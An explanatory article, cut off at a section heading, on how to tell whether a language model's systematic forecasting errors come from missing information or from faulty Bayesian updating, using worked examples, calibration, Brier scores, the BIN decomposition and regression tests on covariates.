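# Telling missing information from faulty updating in a model's systematic errors

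## How a model can be wrong in the same direction again and again

Language models often estimate how likely something is, such as whether a patient has a disease or a bill will pass. Some of the error in these probabilities is random, so an estimate may be a little too high one time and a little too low the next. A systematic error goes in the same direction across many similar cases, so averaging more answers does not remove it. A model may make such an error because it lacks a relevant fact or because it draws the wrong conclusion from a fact it has. Both causes can produce the same probabilities. Researchers in economics and machine learning have built tests to tell them apart.

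Models can be consistently late in forecasting scientific progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, with scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked when an advance would become public, all six tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. Another question gave the record as of April 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a test in which AI agents operate a computer, as 79.6% and asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. A forecaster whose dates are too late in this way gives too low a probability to statements such as "this will happen by the end of May".

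The models' lean towards late dates did not carry over to every kind of question. When Wu and colleagues asked for a Yes or No on whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards Yes and most of the others towards No. So general pessimism about science does not fully explain the late dates. The models may not have known how fast the OSWorld record had been climbing since their training ended, or they may have known enough about earlier records to expect a quick rise but given that knowledge too little weight.

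### From question to number

A language model answers a question using information from its training and from the prompt. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal weights until the model predicts large amounts of text well, and many facts from that text end up in the weights. Training text stops at a cutoff date. The prompt contains the question, any instructions, and any accompanying documents. The model's information set is the prompt plus whatever the model can recall from training when it predicts.

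Most current models then write out some reasoning, with each word depending on those before it, and report a number at the end. A forecasting agent also searches for information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), an agent could make up to 100 tool calls per question to search for pages and read them before it returned a probability. The pages it reads become part of its information set, which leaves out anything it never looks for.

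The reasoning a model writes before giving a probability has a large effect on that probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case was associated with which piece of reasoning came before. A single low answer is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error. Detecting one takes many cases, preferably with repeated answers to each.

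### Five causes

Suppose that in April a model gives a 20% probability to the OSWorld record reaching 83% by the end of May, and that its estimates for similar records are also too low. At least five things could cause these underestimates.

1. Missing information: a developer has announced a stronger model, and neither the prompt nor the training text mentions it.
2. Recall failure: the training text did describe the announcement, but the model does not retrieve it when it answers this question.
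3. Mistaken assumption: the model has the announcement in view and wrongly treats such announcements as publicity that rarely precedes a record.
4. Faulty updating: the model correctly rates the announcement as strong evidence, and then hardly moves its estimate.
5. A gap between report and behaviour: the model says 20%, but its advice on whether to prepare a harder test makes sense only at a much higher probability.

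In real cases, the cause of an error is seldom obvious. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) describes a model that was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, it correctly answered No with 0.85 confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it switched to Yes with 0.65 confidence. Karkar and Chopra call this "rumour overweighting", a name that fits two of the five causes. The error may have come from a mistaken assumption that such headlines usually come true. Or the model may have judged the headlines about right and still changed its forecast too much.

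The cause is just as hard to identify when a model appears to update too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), two small models had to classify whether a piece of news should raise a forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and they strongly favoured leaving it unchanged. The models may have given the news too little weight, or they may have wrongly judged it irrelevant.

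Identifying the fifth cause requires evidence from outside the forecast. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that calls an event 60% likely and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two units or loses one, so at 60% it gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units on average, and it breaks even at a probability of one third. The refusal suggests that the model did not base its choice on the 60% estimate, although strong risk aversion would also explain it.

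Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a subtler gap in medical diagnosis. They asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same patient in another. In all sixteen pairings of model and task, knowing the decision as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis, so the probability had left out some of what the model had worked out about the patient. The extra information was modest for the stronger models. Adding the decision cut prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that for the most capable models, a single stated probability predicts other answers and decisions almost as well as all the model's other responses together. The fifth cause is therefore real, but it is less likely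 to explain a large error in a strong model than in a weak one.

These causes describe what goes wrong when a model answers, but not how the fault got into the model. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces human-like biases in models to the habits of thought in the training text, the architecture, and the later training in which human raters reward some answers over others. A mistaken assumption could come from any of the three.

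### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say that a model moved "too little" requires a standard for the right amount, and Bayes' rule provides it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, because the event has one chance of happening for every four of not happening. The probability before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then

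posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The 20% forecast is the prior, and the announcement of a stronger model is the evidence. If such an announcement has a 60% chance of appearing when the record is about to be broken and a 20% chance when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

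Many tests use the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because it turns multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the prior of 20% becomes −1.39, the evidence adds 1.10, and the posterior is −0.29, which is again 43%. A model that accepts the likelihood ratio of 3 but reports only 25% is updating faultily, because it has added only about a quarter of that amount. Another model might report 25% because it wrongly puts the chance of an announcement at 45% when no record is coming. Its likelihood ratio is then 60/45, or 4/3, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly to get from 20% to exactly 25%.

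Work of this kind often refers to a model's "beliefs". Here a belief is only an elicited probability, the number a model gives when asked for one. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, also treats elicited probabilities as observable commitments and does not assume that they match an inner state. How an experimenter elicits the number still matters. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs. It issues the prompt five times in a separate context, so that the decision does not influence the probability, and averages the answers to reduce scatter.

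### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration and the Brier score compare a model's probabilities with what happened, whereas Bayes' rule compares them with each other. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability p happen in a share p of cases, so about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely occur. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 43% scores about 0.33. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

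Calibration doesn't measure how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. If half of a set of events happen, assigning 50% to each is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will happen. A forecaster who assigns 90% to every event that happens and 10% to every event that doesn't has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, yet is underconfident by ten points throughout.

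Measuring calibration also takes more cases than one might expect. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four agents forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The agents' favourites won more often than the stated probabilities implied, but so did favourites in the betting market, where sides priced near 62% won 78% of the time. The tournament had unusually few upsets, which would make even a sound forecaster look underconfident, so the agents' results are not clear evidence of a systematic error.

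Common summaries of calibration also leave out the direction of the error. Expected calibration error groups forecasts by their stated probability, takes the gap between probability and outcome in each group, and averages the gaps, ignoring their signs. To measure the direction, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models in *OptimismBench* for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the matching bad outcome. The two should add up to 100%. The average total was above 100% for 14 models and below 100% for two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

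Cho and Koshiyama call the first group optimistic and the second pessimistic, but the total alone doesn't support those labels. A model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure also has a total above 100%, and it has overstated both. By itself, the total measures a lean towards whichever outcome the question names. The lean disappeared when the prompt stated the base rate, the share of such cases that turn out well, which gave the models a probability to repeat instead of having to estimate one.

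### Why the cause matters

Accuracy and Brier scores penalize errors without showing whether missing information or faulty updating caused them, and the two causes need different remedies. A model that lacks facts needs retrieval or new training data. Wang and colleagues found that search improved the Brier score of all eight models they tested, and that the gain depended closely on how many pages a model read. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without tools, read less than one page per question and gained less than average. Some agents still made errors because they preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, and others because they applied correct evidence to the wrong case, and reading more pages would not obviously fix either problem.

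More information can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Karkar and Chopra added news to their questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Each category had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven questions and its exact size means little, but the results are a reason not to treat retrieval as a general fix.

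When a model stores a fact but fails to recall it, the remedy is better elicitation, such as different wording or room to reason before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but cannot name the band when asked who played their first gig at that venue. Frontier models store most of the facts in the paper's test and still fail to recall many, so this problem is commonly misdiagnosed, and a larger training set would be an expensive way to address it.

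Faulty updating calls for a change in training. Atwell and colleagues took each model's own prior and likelihoods, computed the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and trained the model towards it. This narrowed the gap between the stated and computed posteriors. But a model with a mistaken assumption about the evidence would learn to follow that assumption more closely. Such a model needs data on how often that kind of evidence has preceded the outcome.

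The repair for the fifth cause depends on whether the number or the behaviour is at fault. Yamin and colleagues mention a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give too much weight to the inconvenience to the patient. Better calibration would fix the agent only in the first case.

### Faithful reasoning and good reasoning

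Reading the cause of an error from a model's written reasoning would save a lot of work, but whether this is possible depends on whether the reasoning is faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the decision. They also prefer the reasoning to be sound, meaning logically correct, but do not strictly require it, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

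In the OSWorld example, a model might write that announcements are only publicity and keep its forecast at 20%. If that assumption determined the forecast, the reasoning is faithful even though the forecast is poor. Another model might write a careful account of release schedules when its forecast came from a habit of answering low whenever a question contains a deadline. Its reasoning is unfaithful even when the forecast turns out well. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) supports this distinction between faithfulness and accuracy, reporting no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across models and datasets.

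*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic preference for answering No that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs, usually by noting which hemisphere each is in. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, which it does, the model still answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the example printed in the paper, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

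Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that such models often settle on an answer and then justify it, but they take another explanation seriously. Changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and it could then reach a different answer from those facts without working backward from an answer. However, they found that models altered the facts in ways that fitted the lean, and that the lean could be partly detected from signals inside the model before any reasoning appeared. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

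## Why the size of an error does not reveal its cause

Missing information, faulty updating and a mistaken assumption can all lead a model to the same wrong probability. Suppose an event has a prior of 0.5, and a report on it is right 80% of the time. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, so the correct posterior is 0.80, but three models give 0.67.

- Model A never reads the report. It reads a garbled copy that reverses the verdict in two cases out of nine, which leaves the copy right two thirds of the time. Model A knows how reliable the copy is.
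- Model B reads the report and knows that it is right 80% of the time, but moves only half the correct distance in log odds. The report is worth 1.39, Model B adds 0.69, and the resulting odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 0.67.
- Model C reads the report, wrongly believes that it is right two thirds of the time, and applies Bayes' rule perfectly to that belief.

Each answer is 13 points too low, and nothing about those 13 points indicates which model gave it.

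### What many cases would show

In a set of 1,800 such cases, the event happens in half. The report is favourable in 900 cases, and the event happens in 720 of these. It is unfavourable in the other 900, and the event happens in 180. Models B and C assign the event a probability of 0.67 after every favourable report and 0.33 after every unfavourable one. So events they rate 67% likely happen 80% of the time, and events they rate 33% likely happen 20%.

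Model A also assigns 0.67 to 900 cases, but they are a different set. In 700 of them the report was favourable and the copy was faithful, and the event happens in 560. In the other 200 the report was unfavourable and the copy reversed it, and the event happens in 40. The event therefore happens in 600 of the 900 cases, or two thirds, so Model A is calibrated. Its error appears only when someone sorts the cases by the true report. Over the 900 cases with a favourable report, Model A assigns 0.67 to 700 and 0.33 to 200, an average of 0.59, while the event happens 80% of the time.

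| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the event happens when the model says 0.67 | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Average forecast when the true report is favourable | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Reliability the model gives for what it read | two thirds | 80% | two thirds |

Model A has the worst Brier score because its evidence is poorer, even though it is the only model that reasons correctly from the evidence it has.

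Models B and C give the same forecast in all 1,800 cases, so collecting more forecasts and outcomes won't tell them apart. Their estimates of the report's reliability differ, and a tester can find these by asking for their likelihoods. Telling both models the true reliability should also move Model C's forecast to 0.80 and leave Model B's unchanged.

### Every test of updating is a joint test

A tester who assumed that all three models had read the report would find that Model A had the largest shortfall and call it the worst updater. The tester would have calculated the shortfall correctly, but the assumption would be wrong. Every test of updating tests both the model's updating rule and the tester's assumption about what information the model had, so a failed test can mean that either is wrong.

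The assumption can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a model can draw on a second, independent report from its training text that is just as reliable and also favourable. It should multiply the odds by 4 twice, giving a probability of 0.94. A tester who knew only about the report in the prompt would call this overreaction. The risk of this mistake is high with language models because outsiders seldom know what was in the training text.

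*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) formally treats a harder case, in which the analyst sees neither the evidence people received nor the rule they applied to it. If people follow Bayes' rule, the changes in their beliefs have the same distribution as the strength of the evidence they received. Small changes can therefore mean that the evidence was weak or that people gave too much weight to their priors.

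Knowing exactly what a model read doesn't remove the ambiguity either, as Models B and C show. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when a faulty updating rule gives the same posteriors as Bayes' rule applied to a wrong picture of the evidence. The prior only has to lie strictly between the posteriors that the faulty rule can produce. Model B's posteriors are 0.33 and 0.67, on either side of its prior of 0.5, so Bayes' rule with a wrong picture of the evidence can match them, as it does in Model C. It could not match a rule that raised the probability after every report, good or bad.

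Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, uses a weaker condition, under which even that rule can pass as Bayesian, because the agent may keep expecting bad news that never arrives. Molavi writes that the results "cast doubt on the feasibility of testing Bayesian updating in many environments".

Measuring a model's forecast of its own future beliefs narrows the possible causes further. Bohren and Hauser show that an agent's updating rule and this forecast are together compatible with at most one set of assumptions about the evidence. Before the report arrives, Model C forecasts that its belief will be 0.67 or 0.33, with equal chances. Suppose Model B forecasts 0.80 or 0.20, but then moves only to 0.67. Its forecast gave that belief no chance, so no set of assumptions about the evidence can make the forecast and the update consistent with Bayes' rule. But if Model B forecasts 0.67 or 0.33,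 it matches Model C on this measurement too, and differs only in stating that the report is right 80% of the time.

Even that statement can mislead. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that is told how reliable a source is and doesn't fully believe it. Model D, for example, might give a probability of 5/9 to the 80% figure being true and 4/9 to the report being a coin toss. It would then put the chance of a favourable report at 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3 if the event is going to happen, and 1/3 if it isn't. Its answer is 0.67. Model D looks like Model B because it can repeat the 80% figure when asked what it was told, but it has updated correctly given its doubts.

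Noor and Yang point out that distrust and faulty updating produce different behaviour. If an agent trusts its source completely, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so making a report ten times rarer under both hypotheses shouldn't change its effect. Most well-known non-Bayesian rules share this property, and so does Model B's. Suppose favourable reports now have an 8% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 2% chance if it isn't, and that usually no report appears. The ratio is still 4, and Model B's estimate is still 0.67. Model D's estimate is only 0.53, because it treats such a rare report as more likely to have come from the coin toss. Noor and Yang compare this to a text message asking for money, which suggests trouble if it comes from a relative and a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. The test works only if the agent's trust stays the same when the stated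 figures change, and an implausible figure might itself reduce trust.

Data from real language models leave the same ambiguity. Cho and Koshiyama broke down the variation in the lean they measured and found that 35% was associated with the model, 24% with the scenario and only 4% with the subject area. This suggests that the lean comes more from the models than from the topics. But a mistaken assumption and faulty updating are both properties of a model, so we can't use the breakdown to tell them apart.

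### Dividing errors into bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) present the BIN model, which divides up forecasting errors using only forecasts and outcomes for many events, with no record of what each forecaster read. They introduce it with an example in which forecasters estimate the chance that a fair coin tossed twice lands heads both times, which is 0.25.

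A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, and in the BIN model, this variation is information. A forecaster who learns nothing and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36 every time, which is bias. A third forecaster hears about an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and also says 0.5 or 0. This variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is noise.

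In the general model, an event happens when a hidden quantity Z* is above zero. Z* has a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean is set by how often such events happen. Each forecaster has a reading of that quantity, Z, and three parameters describe how Z relates to Z*:

- bias, μ, is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information, γ, is the covariance of Z with Z*, and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience);
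- noise, δ, is the variance of Z minus γ, the part of the variation that doesn't follow Z*.

The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Satopää and colleagues estimate the parameters from the forecasts. Roughly, they infer bias by comparing the average forecast with the frequency of the events, information from how closely the forecasts follow the outcomes, and noise from the spread that remains. A sampling algorithm finds which parameter values are probable given the data. It fits two groups of forecasters together, so it can estimate, for example, the probability that training made a group less noisy. To find how much each parameter contributes to a difference in Brier scores, they switch the parameters from one group's values to the other's, one at a time. The order of switching affects the result, so they average over all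 six orders.

Satopää and colleagues applied this to the forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. They analysed forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, and phrased every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Changes happened about 19% of the time, and most groups overestimated their probability.

Noise was the largest source of error. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing noise would cut the Brier score of a typical comparison group by about 50%, removing bias would cut it by about 25%, and full information would account for the remaining 25%. These are rounded figures for several comparisons. For untrained people working alone, the shares were about 50% for noise, 33% for bias and 16% for information. The organisers designed a training course to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates,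 but for people working alone it lowered the Brier score by 6.2% through less noise and by only 0.8% through less bias.

The method assumes that the hidden quantities are normally distributed, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent of each other. In simulations, moderate violations of normality and independence did little harm. The assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise matters more for finding causes. Forecasters who knew about their bias and noise would correct for them, and their forecasts would look identical to those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information. The garbling in Model A's copy of the report is random, but Model A corrects for it, so the method would record less information and no noise. If Model A treated the copy as the real report and forecast 0.80, the same garbling would count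 as noise.

The method works less well for Models B and C. Satopää and colleagues class both overconfidence and underconfidence as noise, but noise can't be negative in their equations, so it can only spread forecasts out further than the evidence justifies. No parameter setting describes forecasts that stay too close to the base rate. With one forecast for each of the 1,800 cases, the best fit is therefore the same for Models A, B and C: no bias, no noise, and information of about 0.16. A model that used the report fully would get about 0.41. The method would attribute all three errors to a lack of information, which is correct only for Model A.

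Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the method to a language model. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 7,000 questions about news events with known outcomes, using a different formula for each version to reward accurate probabilities. They then tested all five on 965 new questions. The version trained with the Brier score and the one trained with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, had almost identical Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the original model.

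The BIN estimates for the two versions were less alike. As a share of the original model's Brier score, the Brier-trained version improved by 3.7% from information and 0.4% from lower noise, while the log-trained version improved by 1.3% from information and 2.6% from lower noise. Both improved by about 6% from lower bias. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the log-trained version had the slightly better average Brier score, but the differences in information and noise remained.

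Both versions started from the same weights, trained on the same questions and read the same articles in the test, so the Brier-trained version's extra information must have come from better use of facts that both versions had. Information in the BIN sense covers only the evidence that affects the forecast, so a low value can mean that a fact was missing, that the model failed to recall it, or that the model read it and ignored it.

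### Errors that several models share

When several models make the same errors, something they have in common may be the cause, but the shared errors alone do not establish this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, defined as forecast minus outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, with individual pairs ranging from 0.74 to 0.82. Some questions dated back to 2019, so the models could have seen the answers in training. After Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty, the correlation was 0.78.

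Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because every model's error depends on the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is too low. Suppose two models start from 0.5 and update perfectly, each on its own report that is right 75% of the time, and the reports' mistakes are independent. The models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, although they share no information gap or updating habit. Each model would have a Brier score of about 0.19, close to the 0.18 of GPT-4o and Gemini in Spiro's data. A better measure would be the correlation between the models' forecasts, calculated separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which is zero in this example.

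The same problem affects Spiro's comparison with people. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those Metaculus forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text, but the two sets of errors come largely from the same questions. On technology, people's and models' forecasts were both about 25 points too high, and the human figure comes from only 16 questions. A run of surprising "no" outcomes would have produced much the same result.

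A firmer sign of shared error is that all three models leaned towards "yes", with probabilities too high by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The models may all lack the same fact, such as how rarely questions of this kind end in "yes", or they may share a habit of reasoning, such as giving too much weight to a detailed description of how something could happen. The Metaculus community's much better Brier score of 0.084 fits both explanations, since its members could follow the news while a question was open and may also have judged that news better.

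Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as sources of the similarity, but doesn't try to separate them. Separating them would still not settle whether the models lack facts or misuse them. Overlapping text, for example, could have left the same fact out of every model, like three copies of Model A reading the same garbled report, or taught every model the same false assumption, like three copies of Model C. Satopää and colleagues make the same point about human forecasters, whose agreement can come from "shared information or shared misconceptions".

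## Testing whether errors follow facts the model already had

Across the 1,800 cases, Model A's errors vary with the true report, which it never saw, but not with the garbled copy it read. Models B and C did read the true report, and their errors vary with it. A tester can therefore look for misused information by checking whether a model's errors vary with a fact it had.

### Why correct predictions leave no pattern

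The error here is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the prediction, so a positive error means the prediction was too low. Spiro's errors have the opposite sign. A model uses its information set correctly if, among all cases where it has the same information, its prediction equals the share in which the event happens. The errors in each such group then average zero.

Now take any covariate, or measured feature of a case, that is part of the model's information. All the cases in a batch have the same value of that covariate, so sorting the cases by it never splits a batch. Each resulting group consists of whole batches with an average error of zero, so its own average error is zero as well. With Y for the outcome, p for the prediction and X for the covariate, the condition is

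E[Y − p | X] = 0 for every X in the information set,

where E[… | X] is the average over cases with the same value of X. To test it, a researcher fits the regression

Y − p = a + bX + u,

in which u is the scatter that remains. If X is either 0 or 1, then a is the average error when X is 0, and b is the difference in average error between the two groups. For a model that uses X correctly, both are zero apart from chance.

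### Three kinds of covariate

The meaning of a nonzero b depends on whether the fact bears on the outcome and whether the model had it.

The model already knows some relevant facts, as Models B and C know the report. After a favourable report, the event happens 13 points more often than they predict, and after an unfavourable one, 13 points less often. The coefficient b is therefore 0.27. Its positive sign means that they changed their predictions too little in response to the report, while a negative sign would mean that they changed them too much. Either way, the model misused information, but b is the same for Model B's faulty updating and Model C's mistaken assumption.

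Other facts are relevant but unknown to the model. For example, the same regression gives Model A a coefficient of 0.41 for the report it never saw. A fact that a model learned in training but fails to recall also counts as unknown. A nonzero b is therefore evidence of misuse only if the model had the fact, which is easiest to confirm when the fact is in the prompt.

The remaining facts are visible but irrelevant, such as the order of the options, a person's name or a filler sentence. A user's opinion is similar if the prompt already contains all the evidence behind it. The outcome doesn't vary with such a feature, so a nonzero b means that the prediction wrongly does.

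| Coefficient b when the covariate is | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true report (favourable = 1) | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| the report as the model read it | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| the model's own prediction | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The covariate in the last row is the model's own prediction, which the model certainly had. Regressing errors on predictions tests calibration. A positive slope means the predictions stay too close to the middle. A negative slope means they are too extreme, or merely that the answers contain random scatter, since an answer that is high by chance also tends to be too high. Averaging repeated answers reduces this scatter.

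### Past errors in a simulated market

A forecaster that learns the result after each round also knows its own past errors. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used this to test six models in simulated markets. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded shares for 30 rounds. Shares paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earned 5% interest, and each share converted to 14 units of cash at the end. A share's fair value was also 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14.

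In every round, each copy forecast the current price and the prices 2, 5 and 10 rounds later. The prompt listed past prices and the copy's own past forecasts, which together showed its past errors. A copy that had guessed too low in one round therefore should not have been predictably too low in the next. Henning and colleagues regressed each copy's current-round error on its error in the previous round, and counted the copies whose slope did not differ significantly from zero.

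GPT-3.5 had the highest share of copies that passed, but it was the least accurate forecaster. Its forecasts for the current round were too high by an average of 1.5 units according to the paper's table, or 2.4 according to its text, and those for ten rounds ahead were too high by 8.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 had the lowest shares of copies that passed, and Claude's average error for the current round was 0.09.

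GPT-3.5 could pass because a constant error doesn't affect the slope. If a forecast is always 1.5 units too high, the last error gives no further help in predicting the next one, and the whole error appears in the intercept, a. When Henning and colleagues tested the average error separately, GPT-3.5 failed at all four horizons. GPT-4o did nearly the opposite, with an average error of only 0.04 for the current round but errors that were correlated with the forecasts for most of its copies.

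Passing this test is also weak evidence, because 30 rounds give only 29 pairs of consecutive errors. With so few pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between consecutive errors only if the correlation is around 0.5 or stronger.

### Randomising an irrelevant feature

The market tests require outcomes, but a test of an irrelevant feature doesn't if the experimenter assigns the feature at random. The slope of the error on X equals the slope of the outcome on X minus the slope of the prediction on X. If a coin toss determines X, the outcome is unrelated to X, so the outcome's slope is zero apart from chance. The experimenter can then regress the prediction on X, and any slope is an influence that X should not have. This works for events that haven't happened yet and for questions with no known answer.

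An experimenter can also give a language model the same case twice in separate conversations, once with the feature and once without it. The two versions in this matched pair differ only in the feature. They have the same outcome, which cancels when the experimenter subtracts one error from the other. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't give independent answers in this way because they can't completely forget their previous thoughts.

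The saving is large. Suppose a feature shifts predictions by d, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. The required numbers are

separate cases: n = 2 × 7.85 × s² / d² in each arm,

matched pairs: n = 7.85 × s² / d² pairs,

where an arm is the group of cases with one version of the feature, and 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution. In the first formula, s is the standard deviation of whatever the experimenter compares, and in the second it is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Outcome errors with a standard deviation of 0.45 correspond to a Brier score of about 0.20. Detecting a shift of 0.02 in them takes about 7,900 cases per arm. If paired predictions differ with a standard deviation of 0.08, about 125 pairs are enough, so 250 answers replace nearly 16,000.

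Part of this gain comes from ignoring outcomes and part from pairing. If predictions vary between cases with a standard deviation of 0.25, an unpaired comparison of predictions needs about 2,450 cases per arm. Pairing removes most of the remaining variation, which comes from differences between the cases.

Averaging repeated answers can further reduce the number of cases needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance of paired differences into real differences between cases and the scatter in each answer. Averaging more answers reduces the scatter. In the example, the variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. Suppose 0.0016 comes from real differences between cases and 0.0024 from the scatter in each of the two answers. Averaging four answers per version reduces the variance to 0.0028 and the number of pairs needed to 55. But this takes 440 answers instead of 250, so averaging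 is worthwhile mainly when cases are scarce. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten cases. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping by passage. Offsetting that increase would take about nine times as many questions.

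### Filler text

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested whether irrelevant text changes the judgments of more than 20 models. They used short stories about the weather, the economy or society in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect, a structure called a collider. The models answered 11 kinds of question, such as how likely one cause is when the effect and the other cause are both present. The stories don't state how common or how strong the causes are, so there is no correct answer from which to calculate an error, but Dettki and colleagues could still compare a model's answers with each other.

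They tested eight conditions by varying three things. The variables' names were either meaningful or random strings of characters, the prompt either contained irrelevant text or didn't, and the model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The irrelevant text was placeholder Latin or a sentence from another story, such as a definition of interest rates.

One measure was "explaining away". If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely. The estimate fell by about 10 percentage points in people and by much more in most models. Irrelevant text made the drop smaller in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Another measure was whether the presence of one cause changed the estimate for the other when the effect was unknown. It should be irrelevant, because the two causes are independent in the story, and most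 models treated it that way. Violations became more common with irrelevant text but remained rarer than in people. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied widely unless it reasoned first.

A simple regression could easily miss the loss of explaining away. Suppose filler makes a model answer 0.60 instead of 0.67 after favourable reports, and 0.40 instead of 0.33 after unfavourable ones. The average prediction stays at 0.50, so the regression's slope on filler is zero, even though the model responds only about 60% as strongly to the evidence. To detect this, the tester has to add the product of filler and evidence as another covariate.

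### Names and list positions

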